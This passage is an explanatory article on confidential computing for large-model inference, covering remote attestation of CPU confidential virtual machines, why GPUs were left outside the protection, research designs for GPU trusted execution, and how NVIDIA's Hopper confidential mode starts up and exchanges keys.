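# Confidential computing on GPUs and the attestation of large-model inference

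## What remote attestation proves about a machine

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that prevent a computer's owner from reading or altering the data a program is using on it. One of its newer uses is protecting hosted language models. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a graphics processor (GPU) in a distant data centre computes the answer, a step called inference. On an ordinary server, the company running the data centre could copy both the question and the model. Remote attestation provides signed proof, which can be checked from afar, of what hardware a machine is and what software it started. Without it, a customer would have only the operator's word that the protection was switched on. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) includes attestation as a requirement in its definition of confidential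 computing.

### Three parties and two secrets

Hosted inference usually involves a user, a model owner and an operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) starts from what each wants to keep from the others. The user may send a medical history or a draft contract, and does not want the operator or the model owner to read the prompt or the answer. The model owner fears that the operator or a customer will copy the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The operator, typically a cloud company, has no comparable secret in the computation but wants to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs, even if one of its administrators turns dishonest or an intruder takes over its servers. It also fears that the model owner could build the inference program with a hidden function that leaks customers' data.

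Ordinary encryption alone cannot keep the weights and the prompt secret during inference. Inference consists largely of multiplying matrices of weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and the processor needs the unencrypted values to do it. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So both the weights and the prompt have to be unencrypted in a machine that belongs to somebody else.

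Engineers distinguish data at rest, in transit and in use. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use, which the processor has loaded into memory to work on. Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a whole computer. The hypervisor, the program that divides up the server, can normally read and write all of the virtual machine's memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, note that cloud companies respond with measures such as background checks and access audits. These measures restrain staff but do not remove the hypervisor's access.

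### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area isolated by hardware, whose code and data the machine's owner and operating system are meant to be unable to read or alter. Intel's older design, SGX, isolated a single application in an "enclave", a word people now use loosely for other kinds of TEE too. The form that matters here is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), in which the TEE is an entire virtual machine. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Both are designed to protect against a hostile host, meaning the operator's hypervisor, operating system and administrators.

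The mechanism depends on a separate encryption key for each CVM. On AMD chips, a small built-in security processor generates a random key and loads it directly into the memory controller, the circuit that all data passes through on its way to the memory chips. Data is readable inside the processor package, and the controller encrypts it as it leaves. A hypervisor that reads the CVM's memory gets ciphertext, and it has no command that retrieves the key. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs Intel's design from public documents and source code. In that design, an Intel-signed program called the TDX Module sits between the hypervisor and the CVM. The module has the encryption engine generate a key that never leaves the engine, and host software that tries to read the private memory gets zeros. Both designs also protect the processor's register contents whenever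 the CVM pauses.

A host that cannot read a page of memory might still replace it. It could save an encrypted page and restore it later, and the CVM would decrypt stale data without noticing. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which CVM owns each 4-kilobyte page and at what address it belongs. If the host reassigns a page, the hardware clears a flag that only the CVM can set again, and the next access raises a fault. TDX gets a similar result with an ownership bit that flips when anything outside the CVM writes to the memory. Neither design guarantees availability, because the host can still starve the CVM of resources or switch it off.

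The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a CVM, this includes the processor, the chip maker's firmware and signing keys, the cryptography, and the software inside the CVM itself. A CVM is designed to exclude the hypervisor and the operator's staff from the TCB, but Asad and colleagues observe that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the server. The protection therefore still depends on that company not attacking the running chip physically.

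### One attestation, step by step

A remote user cannot see whether these protections are in place. An operator could run the same software in an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential, and the user could not tell from its replies. Attestation is designed to let the user distinguish a confidential virtual machine from an ordinary one.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by sending a prompt or a key. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the attester's signing key, and a reference value provider supplies the known-good values that the verifier compares with the evidence.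 One organisation can fill several of these roles. The relying party may pass the evidence to the verifier itself (the RFC's "background-check" model), or the attester may obtain a signed result once and show it to many relying parties (the "passport" model).

If the host runs the verifier, the customer still has to trust the host. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) examined the major public clouds and found that most of their confidential offerings still made customers rely on the provider to perform attestation.

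The evidence rests on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a component, recorded when the machine loads it: a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. AMD's security processor builds its launch measurement page by page. Writing *d* for the running value, each new page gives

*d*(new) = SHA-384( *d*(old), SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions )

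where SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Because each value feeds into the next, the final one depends on every measured page, on where it sits and on the order of loading.

Now an invented example. A model owner has put its encrypted weights on a rented server and wants to release the decryption key only to its own inference software. It cannot simply build the key into the software image, since, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes, the processor needs an unencrypted workload to start from, so the initial code is no secret. The key has to arrive later, after a check. The model owner runs a key server that acts as both verifier and relying party; the CVM is the attester. Beforehand, the owner builds the image, calculates the measurement it should produce, and stores the result, 7c1e…a94f, as the reference value. (The full value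 would run to 96 hexadecimal digits.)

1. The key server draws a fresh random number, the nonce 51d0…2b6e, and sends it to the CVM.
2. Software in the CVM generates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It hands the nonce and a hash of the public key to the hardware, which reserves 64 bytes of its report for data of this sort.
3. The hardware adds the measurement it recorded at launch, its firmware versions and its security settings, and signs the whole. The signed statement is the quote. AMD's security processor signs directly. On Intel machines the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check, and a small SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, checks it and signs.
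4. The key server verifies the signature and follows the certificates upwards. For AMD they run from the individual chip's key through an intermediate key to AMD's root key; for Intel, from the quoting enclave's key through a platform certificate to Intel. It also checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
5. It compares the contents: the nonce with the one it sent, the measurement with the reference value, the firmware versions with the oldest it will accept. It also makes sure that debugging, which would open the CVM to inspection, is off.
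6. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key whose hash is in the quote. Only the holder of the private half, inside the CVM, can decrypt it.

All of these messages pass through the host, which can delay or discard them. It gains little by tampering:

| What the host does | What the key server receives | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adds code to the image that logs every prompt | Good signature, right nonce, measurement e03b…115c | Measurement against reference value |
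| Sends a quote it saved yesterday | Good signature, right measurement, nonce 9f42…c07d | Nonce |
| Runs the image unprotected and writes its own quote | Right measurement and nonce, signed with a key that no chip maker has certified | Certificate chain |
| Alters the measurement in a genuine quote | Right measurement and nonce, signature that does not fit them | Signature |

The top row of the table shows why a valid signature alone proves little. The operator owns genuine chips and can get a valid signature over any image, including a malicious one. A verifier that stopped after step 4 would accept it. The public key in step 2 prevents a different attack, in which the host could forward the nonce to an uncompromised machine, return that machine's quote, and receive the secret elsewhere.

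The reference value needs as much care as the signature. Asad and colleagues point out that a timestamp in a file or an unpinned software library is enough to change the measurement, so anyone who wants to recompute the value independently needs a build process that produces byte-for-byte identical output.

### What follows from a valid quote

Once every check has passed, the key server can conclude that a genuine processor of a known type, with known firmware, started a CVM from exactly the measured code. It can also conclude that software in that CVM supplied the public key, and that the hardware signed the quote after the nonce was created. These conclusions assume that the chip's signing secrets have not leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret from one generation of AMD server chips, which lets an attacker forge quotes.

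The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the hardware may have measured the software weeks earlier, when the CVM started. If an attacker has broken in through a bug since then, the launch measurement is still the same.

The measured code can also include less than a customer expects. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first small program to run, and leaves out the operating system and the files on disk. One remedy is to put hashes of the operating system's kernel and start-up settings into the firmware image, so that the launch measurement reflects them too. Another is to use the four runtime registers that Intel provides. Software can extend each register but never overwrite it; the new value is the SHA-384 hash of the old value joined to the new entry. The firmware can record the kernel there, the kernel can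 record what it loads next, and so on. Every step must be recorded, and the verifier needs a reference value for each one.

A measurement identifies software but does not show how it behaves. If the reference value belongs to an image with a back door, a machine running that image will still produce a valid quote. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the parties each build the program from the same source and compare the results, so that none of them has to trust another's compiler. This rules out secretly substituting a different program but does not catch mistakes in the source.

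A quote also doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes TDX evidence as measurements and a certificate chain leading to Intel, which together show that a legitimate Intel platform produced the quote. That platform could be in a guarded data center or in someone's garage. AMD's reports can include an identifier for the individual chip, but it doesn't reveal the chip's location, and cloud companies can choose a signing key that omits the identifier. Not knowing who has physical access to the machine is a considerable gap for a design that doesn't promise protection against invasive physical attacks.

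The basic CPU quote covers the processor and the virtual machine running on it. It contains no measurements of the server's other devices, including the GPU, which performs nearly all of a large model's computation.

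## Why attestation stopped at the CPU and what that left exposed

Intel and AMD designed confidential virtual machines on the assumption that any device in the server might be hostile. They therefore left network cards, disks and GPUs outside the protection, along with the hypervisor.

Devices are a risk because direct memory access (DMA) lets them read and write the server's memory without the processor transferring the data. If DMA worked on a CVM's private memory, anyone who controlled a network card could read or change that memory. The hardware therefore denies devices access to it.

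### Disks can work with ciphertext and GPUs cannot

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how disks and network cards work under this rule. Software in the CVM applies TLS or disk encryption while the data are still in private memory, then copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer in unprotected shared memory, which devices can reach. This works because a disk only has to return the bytes it received, and a network card only has to forward them. A malicious disk can lose or withhold the data but cannot read them.

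A GPU's programs and their inputs must be in plaintext in its own memory while it computes, so any encryption has to end inside the GPU. That would require a place in the GPU to store a key hidden from the host, proof that the key was going to a real GPU, and an agreed way to admit the device to the trusted environment. Ordinary GPUs offered none of these, and outsiders could not easily add them.

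One reason attestation stopped at the CPU is that GPU hardware is closed. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) had to work out the instruction format of NVIDIA's A100 by decoding samples of existing code. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found no public specification for starting up an AMD RX 6900 XT, so it recorded one start-up sequence and used that as its standard of correctness.

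Identity was another gap. A CPU quote relies on a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) listed such a secret among the additions a GPU would need for attestation. Mai and colleagues, working with an unmodified GPU, instead assumed that customers know which server slot it is plugged into.

CVMs also had no established procedure for checking a device and then admitting it. Mai and colleagues had to assume a trusted path to the GPU. Their prototype relies on AMD's SEV-TIO for this path. SEV-TIO is a form of trusted I/O that lets an attested device access private memory directly.

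### One prompt on an ordinary GPU

In the previous section's hypothetical example, the model owner's key server checked a CVM's quote and released the key to the weights. Suppose the machine running the CVM also contains an ordinary GPU. The CVM decrypts the weights and receives a user's prompt over a TLS connection that ends inside the CVM, so both are now in private memory. A host that tries to read them there gets ciphertext or zeros.

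Next, the weights have to reach the GPU. DMA cannot fetch them from private memory, so software in the CVM first copies them to the staging buffer. This time they are in plaintext, because the GPU has no key to decrypt them. The host can copy the entire model as it loads, or alter it. Every prompt later takes the same unencrypted route.

The data travel from the buffer across PCIe, the link between a processor and its add-in cards. Someone with physical access can attach equipment there to record or change the traffic. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

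The data are no safer once they reach GPU memory. A PCIe card exposes its memory and control registers to the server as address ranges. Gu and colleagues report that when an NVIDIA GPU is not in confidential mode, the host's administrators can freely read and modify both. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, so an administrator who missed the transfer can copy them later. GPU memory also holds the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for the text so far, from which an attacker may be able to infer that text. An administrator could also change some of the weights so that the model gave different answers.

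The host can use the control registers to direct what the GPU does. Volos and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the address or parameters of the program the GPU is about to run, or maps a victim's GPU memory into the attacker's own command queue. None of this requires breaking into the CVM. Gu and colleagues measured how much is exposed by reading the 16-megabyte register space of an H100 outside confidential mode, four bytes at a time. About 8% of some 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value, or roughly 330,000 readable fields. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do.

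Now suppose the key server requests another quote with a fresh nonce. It receives a valid one, because copying the weights out of the GPU changes nothing that the quote measures. The processor is still genuine, its firmware is current, the CVM started from the expected image, and debugging is off. The model owner could write inference software that rejects an unprotected GPU, but an ordinary GPU supplies no evidence that the software can check.

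### Running the model without trusting the GPU

The simplest remedy is to run the whole computation on the CPU. The weights and prompts then never leave private memory and the CPU quote covers everything, but inference is slower. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's H20 GPU at over 145 trillion operations a second and a modern server CPU at around 1.2 trillion. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, about eight to one.

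Another approach is to run the large computations on an untrusted GPU and have the TEE check the results, which can take much less work than computing them. Suppose the GPU returns *C* as the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*. The TEE picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm and dating from 1977, takes about 3*n*² multiplications, against *n*³ for computing the product the ordinary way, and a wrong *C* will very probably fail it. Earlier systems used it to check the matrix multiplications of a neural network and ran the remaining steps inside the TEE.

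This division works poorly for language models. In attention, the model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) against the tokens before it, takes the exponential of every score, and uses the results as weights in an average. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the table of scores has 36 million entries, and each of the model's many attention heads has its own table. The older systems have to move these tables into the TEE for the exponentials and then back to the GPU.

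Chen and colleagues' system, VeriAttn, leaves the exponentials on the GPU as well. Let *E* be the table of exponentials, *V* the matrix of values to be averaged, and *U* what the GPU returns as the product *EV*. The TEE holds a secret random vector *w* and accepts *U* only if

max | *E*(*Vw*) − *Uw* | ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is there because GPUs round their results, so even an honest *U* is slightly off. The vector has to be secret, since a GPU that knew it could choose errors that cancel out. To check a row of exponentials *y*₁, *y*₂, … against the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, the TEE picks secret whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … and tests whether

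log( *y*₁^*a*₁ · *y*₂^*a*₂ · … ) ≈ *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + …

The two sides agree if every *y* really is the exponential of its score. One logarithm for each row then replaces an exponential for each entry. The saving is large on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights:

| What the TEE checks | Time to check | Time to recompute in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, 6,000-token prompt | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
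| Weighted sums, 6,000-token prompt | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
| Exponentials, one new token after 10,000 | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
| Weighted sums, one new token after 10,000 | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

Chen and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 14 billion weights on an Intel TDX machine with an H20. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the older division of labour, and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running everything in the TEE. With 10,000-token outputs, it generated each token 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than the older method and 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than the TEE alone. For the output tests, the researchers limited the GPU's KV cache to 2,000 tokens, although the card had 96 gigabytes of memory. This probably exaggerates VeriAttn's advantage over the older method, which has to move more data when the cache is small. A system based on cryptographic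 proofs was about a hundred times slower. The comparison does not include the same GPU running without any checks, so it doesn't show how much speed a service would lose by adopting VeriAttn.

For each check in the table, the researchers corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 runs, shifting the affected entries by about 1%. VeriAttn rejected every corrupted run and accepted all 1,000 clean runs. The errors were random. An attacker who knows roughly how large the tolerance is could instead try many small changes that stay within it, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well that would work.

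The larger limitation is that VeriAttn protects only integrity. Chen and colleagues treat confidentiality as a separate problem, so the host can read everything the GPU processes. Some older systems hid the inputs from the GPU. For a single multiplication by weights *W*, the TEE can add a random mask *R* to its data *X*, have the GPU compute (*X* + *R*)*W*, and subtract *RW*, which it computed in advance. VeriAttn saves time by having the GPU run a chain of multiplications and exponentials before returning anything, and existing masking schemes do not directly support removing a mask after such a chain. VeriAttn therefore helps a user worried about a tampered answer, but not a model owner worried about stolen weights.

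### Redesigning the GPU or the path to it

To keep the host from seeing the data, the hardware has to block its access. In 2018, Volos and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, proposed the most direct way of doing this, a design called Graviton. On an ordinary GPU, the driver, the program that operates the device, controls where each customer's data go in GPU memory, so a compromised driver can map one customer's page into another's address space. Graviton moves that control to the command processor, the part of the GPU that receives instructions and passes them on. The driver can still request where to put data, but the command processor records who owns each 4-kilobyte page and rejects any request that would break the ownership rules, much as SEV-SNP does for a CVM's memory. On a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, the record takes up 12 megabytes.

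Graviton also divides GPU memory into a region that the host can use, a region that only the GPU's engines can use, and a small hidden region for the command processor's records and keys. For attestation, the maker burns a secret into the chip. Each time it starts, the GPU generates a new signing key and certifies it with that secret. It then signs a quote that includes its firmware version and whether debugging is on. The application checks the quote, obtains a session key, and from then on encrypts its commands and data. NVIDIA's confidential mode has several of the same elements.

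Volos and colleagues chose not to encrypt GPU memory, because encryption with integrity checks would use up bandwidth that GPUs badly need. They argued that it was unnecessary on server GPUs, whose memory is in the same package as the processor, where tapping the connections is extremely hard. Leaving memory unencrypted also avoided changes to the GPU's cores and memory controller. Because the researchers could not alter a finished chip, they used NVIDIA Titan cards with open-source drivers and had the host emulate the missing hardware. Machine-learning benchmarks ran 17% to 33% slower, mostly because of encrypting and decrypting traffic.

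*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a design that leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the hardware and software around it. HIX moves the driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave. New processor instructions reserve the GPU's registers and memory for that enclave alone. The PCIe root complex, which routes traffic to the devices, discards any later attempt to change that routing. Bulk data is encrypted in transit, and a small program on the GPU decrypts it. On an ordinary server this encryption would not protect the data, because the host could read the key from GPU memory. The modified processor in HIX blocks that access.

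HIX also existed only in emulation, connected to a real GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. It was about 27% slower on average across a set of standard benchmarks. Multiplying large matrices took only 6% longer, while adding them took about two and a half times as long, because addition needs little computation for the amount of data moved. Keeping the GPU unmodified also limited security. Because the GPU holds no secret to check, HIX verifies the card's start-up firmware and then resets the card. HIX does not defend against physical attacks on the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory.

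A computation can leak information even when its traffic is encrypted. Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected in *Telekine* that proposals for GPU TEEs had left side channels open, such as the time each GPU program takes to run.

### Building trust in software

Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to verify the code running on GPUs that people already owned, partly by timing it. An SGX enclave on the same machine sends the GPU a random challenge and a program that calculates a checksum over its own code. The program occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and all their registers, so an attacker who inserts extra instructions will either get the checksum wrong or take longer. If the right answer arrives on time, the enclave treats the program as genuine and agrees on a key with it.

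The method detected the smallest possible change, but by only 0.0002 seconds. An unmodified run of 100,000 rounds took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964. When they added a single instruction that does nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds.

That test left out a defence that SAGE needs. An attacker can run an altered program while calculating the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. To prevent this, the program has to keep rewriting parts of itself, and the GPU must reload its instructions each time. The A100 has no command to reload them, so the program has to overflow the instruction cache instead. This reduced the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, which leaves idle time an attacker could use. Ivanov and colleagues found a version that restored full speed, but they judged it impractical because the enclave's side of the check took 497 seconds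 on one processor and 2,337 on another. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem with little or no change to the hardware.

SAGE has other weaknesses against a hostile host. It treats the GPU driver as trustworthy even though the driver runs outside the enclave. The verifier has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed. A timing test also cannot stop the host from reading GPU memory, where the data are in plaintext once the workload starts.

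Before a GPU program runs, Honeycomb's checker reads the machine code and tries to prove that every memory access stays within its allotted region. If it cannot prove this for an access, the developer has to add a runtime check. Other small trusted programs stand between the application, the driver and the GPU, so neither the driver nor the host's operating system needs to be trusted. The trusted code comes to about 83,000 lines, one-eighteenth as much as in an ordinary Linux setup.

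Neural networks suit this method well because their programs consist mostly of matrix operations with regular access patterns. Mai and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2% for the language model BERT and none for training a small GPT model. Both models had fewer than 130 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the GPU was a consumer card with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the prototype, the virtual machine that contained the GPU driver did not yet run under SEV-SNP, because passing the card through to it was difficult. Without trusted I/O, the fallback is to take control of the PCIe paths early in the server's start-up and rely on tamper detection against physical attacks, which makes the customer of a rented server dependent on the operator again.

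### Why the GPU's maker had to act

Wu, Tian and Kim wrote in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* that existing designs either needed new hardware, which kept current systems from adopting them, or relied on untrusted software such as the GPU driver. Graviton needed a chip change that only a GPU maker could make. HIX needed a CPU maker's cooperation and would still have left the bus open to physical attack. The software approaches avoided new silicon, but SAGE was hampered by an instruction missing from the A100, and Honeycomb by specifications that AMD had not published. A cloud company could not have fixed these problems by itself.

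The GPU's maker can put a secret in each chip during manufacture and certify the matching key, as CPU makers do. It also writes the firmware and can block the host's access to memory and registers inside the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues identify the fixed design of commercial GPUs as one of the greatest obstacles to the earlier research, and describe the confidential mode that NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation as the first commercial solution. Chen and colleagues were still working on untrusted GPUs in 2026, partly because smaller providers often run a mixture of cheaper cards that lack such a mode.

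## Starting a GPU in confidential mode

On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the operator's host still decides whether to turn on confidential mode, which virtual machine gets the GPU, and when to reset it. NVIDIA aims to stop the host from using those powers to read or change what the GPU is working on.

### What NVIDIA assumes about the host

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe the GPU's threat model as an extension of the one for CVMs. (The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, presented a revised version at MLSys in 2026.) The attacker controls the host's software and may also have physical access to the server. They can record or alter traffic on the PCIe bus and install different firmware on the card. They can change the card's settings, including the confidential mode, through either the host's operating system or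 the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. They can also reassign the GPU from one virtual machine to another to look for leftover data.

As with CVMs, the threat model excludes denial of service. It also excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe the connections between the GPU's cores and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the cores in the same package. Gu and colleagues call such probing attacks highly impractical.

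NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) distinguishes "basic" physical attacks, which confidential mode should stop, from "sophisticated" ones, which it need not. Its basic attacks include the use of interposers (small boards inserted into a connection to observe or disturb it) on PCIe or on the server's main memory. NVIDIA's hardware can protect only the PCIe side. For main memory, it relies on the encryption built into the Intel or AMD processor, so a weakness in that encryption also undermines the GPU's protection.

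### What the operator has to set up

The GPU's confidential mode works only together with a CVM, so the server needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. On AMD processors, Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV but recommend the newer SEV-SNP. A customer has good reason to insist on SEV-SNP, because plain SEV lacks the page-ownership checks that stop a host from swapping old memory contents back in.

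The GPU firmware, driver and operating-system kernels also have to be recent enough, and the minimum versions have risen quickly. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100's confidential mode gave an example setup for the first release, in 2023, with Linux kernel 5.19 and driver 535.86. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) pair driver 580.65.06 with kernel 6.11 on AMD servers and a modified 6.12 on Intel servers. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's list of supported platforms requires kernel 6.17 or later on both AMD and Intel servers.

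*Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2024) lists the steps, in order, for setting up an Intel server with an H100. The operator first installs a host kernel that supports TDX, because the standard Ubuntu 22.04 kernel would not start with TDX already on. They then enable memory encryption, TDX and SGX in the motherboard's settings, restart, and check the kernel's log to confirm that TDX is running. Next, they run an NVIDIA script on the host that sets the GPU's mode and resets the card. Finally, they reserve the GPU for direct use by a virtual machine and launch the CVM with the GPU attached. They must reserve the GPU again each time the host restarts.

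The script accepts the values `on`, `off` and `devtools`. Developers use `devtools` to find out why a program is slow. It encrypts transfers just as `on` does but leaves the GPU's performance counters running, and these could reveal what a program is doing. The example in Nertney's guide selects `devtools`, and its sample CVM has the root password 123456. Both are reasonable for testing, but if an operator copied the commands into a live service, the GPU would run confidential workloads normally but without full protection.

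According to NVIDIA's platform requirements, the host should confirm before launching anything that the CPU's protections, the GPU's firmware and the launch software are in the expected state. These checks catch an operator's honest mistakes, but they give a remote customer no evidence because the host performs them on itself.

### From reset to the first program

With the server ready, the GPU goes through a fixed sequence, which NVIDIA's introduction and white paper describe in similar terms:

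1. The host selects confidential mode. The card keeps the setting in a small permanent memory chip.
2. The host resets the GPU, because the setting takes effect only after a reset.
3. The GPU's firmware wipes the memory and internal state.
4. The firmware puts up a firewall around the GPU's registers and memory, and only then enables the PCIe connection.
5. The CVM starts, and the NVIDIA driver inside it agrees on secret keys with the GPU.
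6. Software in the CVM collects the GPU's attestation report, and a verifier checks it.
7. The CVM marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept programs.
8. When the customer has finished, the host resets the GPU and the firmware wipes it again.

The host triggers several of these steps, but their order limits what the host can gain. Suppose the model owner's weights are on the GPU and an administrator switches confidential mode off. The change takes effect only at the next reset, which ends the model owner's session. The firmware then clears the GPU's memory before the host can reach it over PCIe. The administrator interrupts the service, which the threat model permits, but does not obtain the weights.

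A host could also leave confidential mode off from the start. No hardware prevents this, so the CVM has to check the GPU's attestation report before it sends anything secret.

### Three security processors and the copy engines

Several components inside the GPU share the work. NVIDIA has published little about them, so Gu and colleagues pieced the design together from outside. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and replaced OpenSSL, a common encryption library, with a modified version that recorded the operations NVIDIA's closed software requested. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. This gave them a good view of everything the CVM sends and receives, but they could not observe the firmware inside the GPU.

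| Component | Main job | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | Driver code and NVIDIA statements |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU's resources and answers the driver's key-agreement handshake | Driver code and monitored exchanges |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts protected commands, and wipes freed memory | Monitored driver calls and patents |
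| Copy engines | Move bulk data, encrypting it on the way out of protected memory and decrypting it on the way in | Driver code and recorded use of keys |

The FSP, GSP and SEC2 are small processors separate from the thousands of cores that run the model. Sources disagree about which of them switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report. In NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both and also creates the protected memory region, but an NVIDIA presentation attributes both to the FSP. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account is right, but they concluded that the difference has no security implications because both processors are inside the trusted computing base.

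### A chain of signed firmware

An attacker who can rewrite the card's firmware could try to install a version that leaks data. To prevent this, NVIDIA digitally signs each processor's firmware, and the processor that starts the firmware checks the signature first.

According to a post on NVIDIA's developer forum that Gu and colleagues cite, the chain runs from the FSP to the GSP to SEC2. Some boards add a separate security chip at the start of the chain, and there both that chip and code fixed permanently in the FSP check the FSP's firmware.

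The next link starts in the CVM, where the driver includes the GSP's firmware, so NVIDIA can update that firmware by issuing a new driver. The driver gives the FSP the location in system memory of the firmware's first part, along with that part's hash, public key and signature. The FSP verifies the first part and starts it, and the first part then fetches, checks and loads the GSP's main firmware.

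Gu and colleagues report that the GSP verifies and starts SEC2, but this last link is largely guesswork because it happens entirely inside the GPU. They suppose that SEC2's firmware also carries an NVIDIA signature, which the GSP checks with a built-in key. They could not find out how NVIDIA installs or updates that firmware.

NVIDIA GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the Volta generation. The next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust, which is the fixed starting point for the chain of start-up checks, and records a measurement of each stage.

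A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued the firmware but not that the firmware is free of bugs. An attacker may use a genuine old release with a known flaw instead of forging one. Gu and colleagues therefore treat signed start-up as insufficient by itself, because someone also has to compare the versions in the attestation report with a list of acceptable ones.

### The firewall on registers and memory

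The firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers, except a few that the host needs to manage the card. It also turns most of the GPU's memory (90% in an example from Gu and colleagues) into the compute protected region, which the host and other devices cannot read or write directly. The rest of the memory stays open and can hold encrypted data on its way in or out.

Once one of the GPU's computing engines has accessed the protected region, the hardware also blocks it from reaching any memory outside, and any attempt causes a fault. Otherwise, a faulty or malicious program could copy a user's prompt in plaintext to unprotected memory, where the host could read it. Data has to leave through a component that encrypts it, usually a copy engine.

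Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode also limits other access to the GPU by disabling the performance counters and the JTAG port, which engineers use to debug chips. The baseboard management controller can read only general information about the card's health.

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by comparing runs of the same scanning program on two H100s, one in ordinary mode (described in the previous section) and one in confidential mode.

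| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The drop in non-zero values, from about 333,000 fields to 1,042 (roughly 320-fold), is more informative than the 99.78% figure. That figure is not the share of registers that the firewall protects, because a zero can mean that the firewall has hidden a register, that no register exists at that address, or that the register really contains zero. Even in ordinary mode, four-fifths of the reads returned errors.

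Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 remaining fields contain. One exposed register holds a pointer that the GPU moves forward each time it records a memory fault. The driver needs this pointer, but the host can also read it. Gu and colleagues consider the leak minor because faults are rare, and they have asked NVIDIA to explain what the other fields do and why they have to stay visible. Their program only read the registers, so the experiment does not show which ones a host could still change.

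### One handshake and 44 keys

The firewall blocks the host from GPU memory, but prompts and weights still cross a bus that the host can monitor. The CVM and the GPU therefore need shared keys that the host doesn't have, even though the host relays every message between them.

They agree on these keys in a session of SPDM, an industry standard by which a device identifies itself and sets up a secure channel. The driver in the CVM starts the exchange and the GSP responds. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the exchange uses the Diffie–Hellman method. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose both sides publicly agree on 5 and 23. The driver secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 5⁴ is divided by 23, which is also 4. The GPU secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The driver then computes 10⁴ and the GPU computes 4³, and both get the remainder 18. The host has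 seen 5, 23, 4 and 10, but not the secret choices. It could find 18 by trial and error with numbers this small, but no known method on ordinary computers can find the shared result in a reasonable time with the sizes used in practice.

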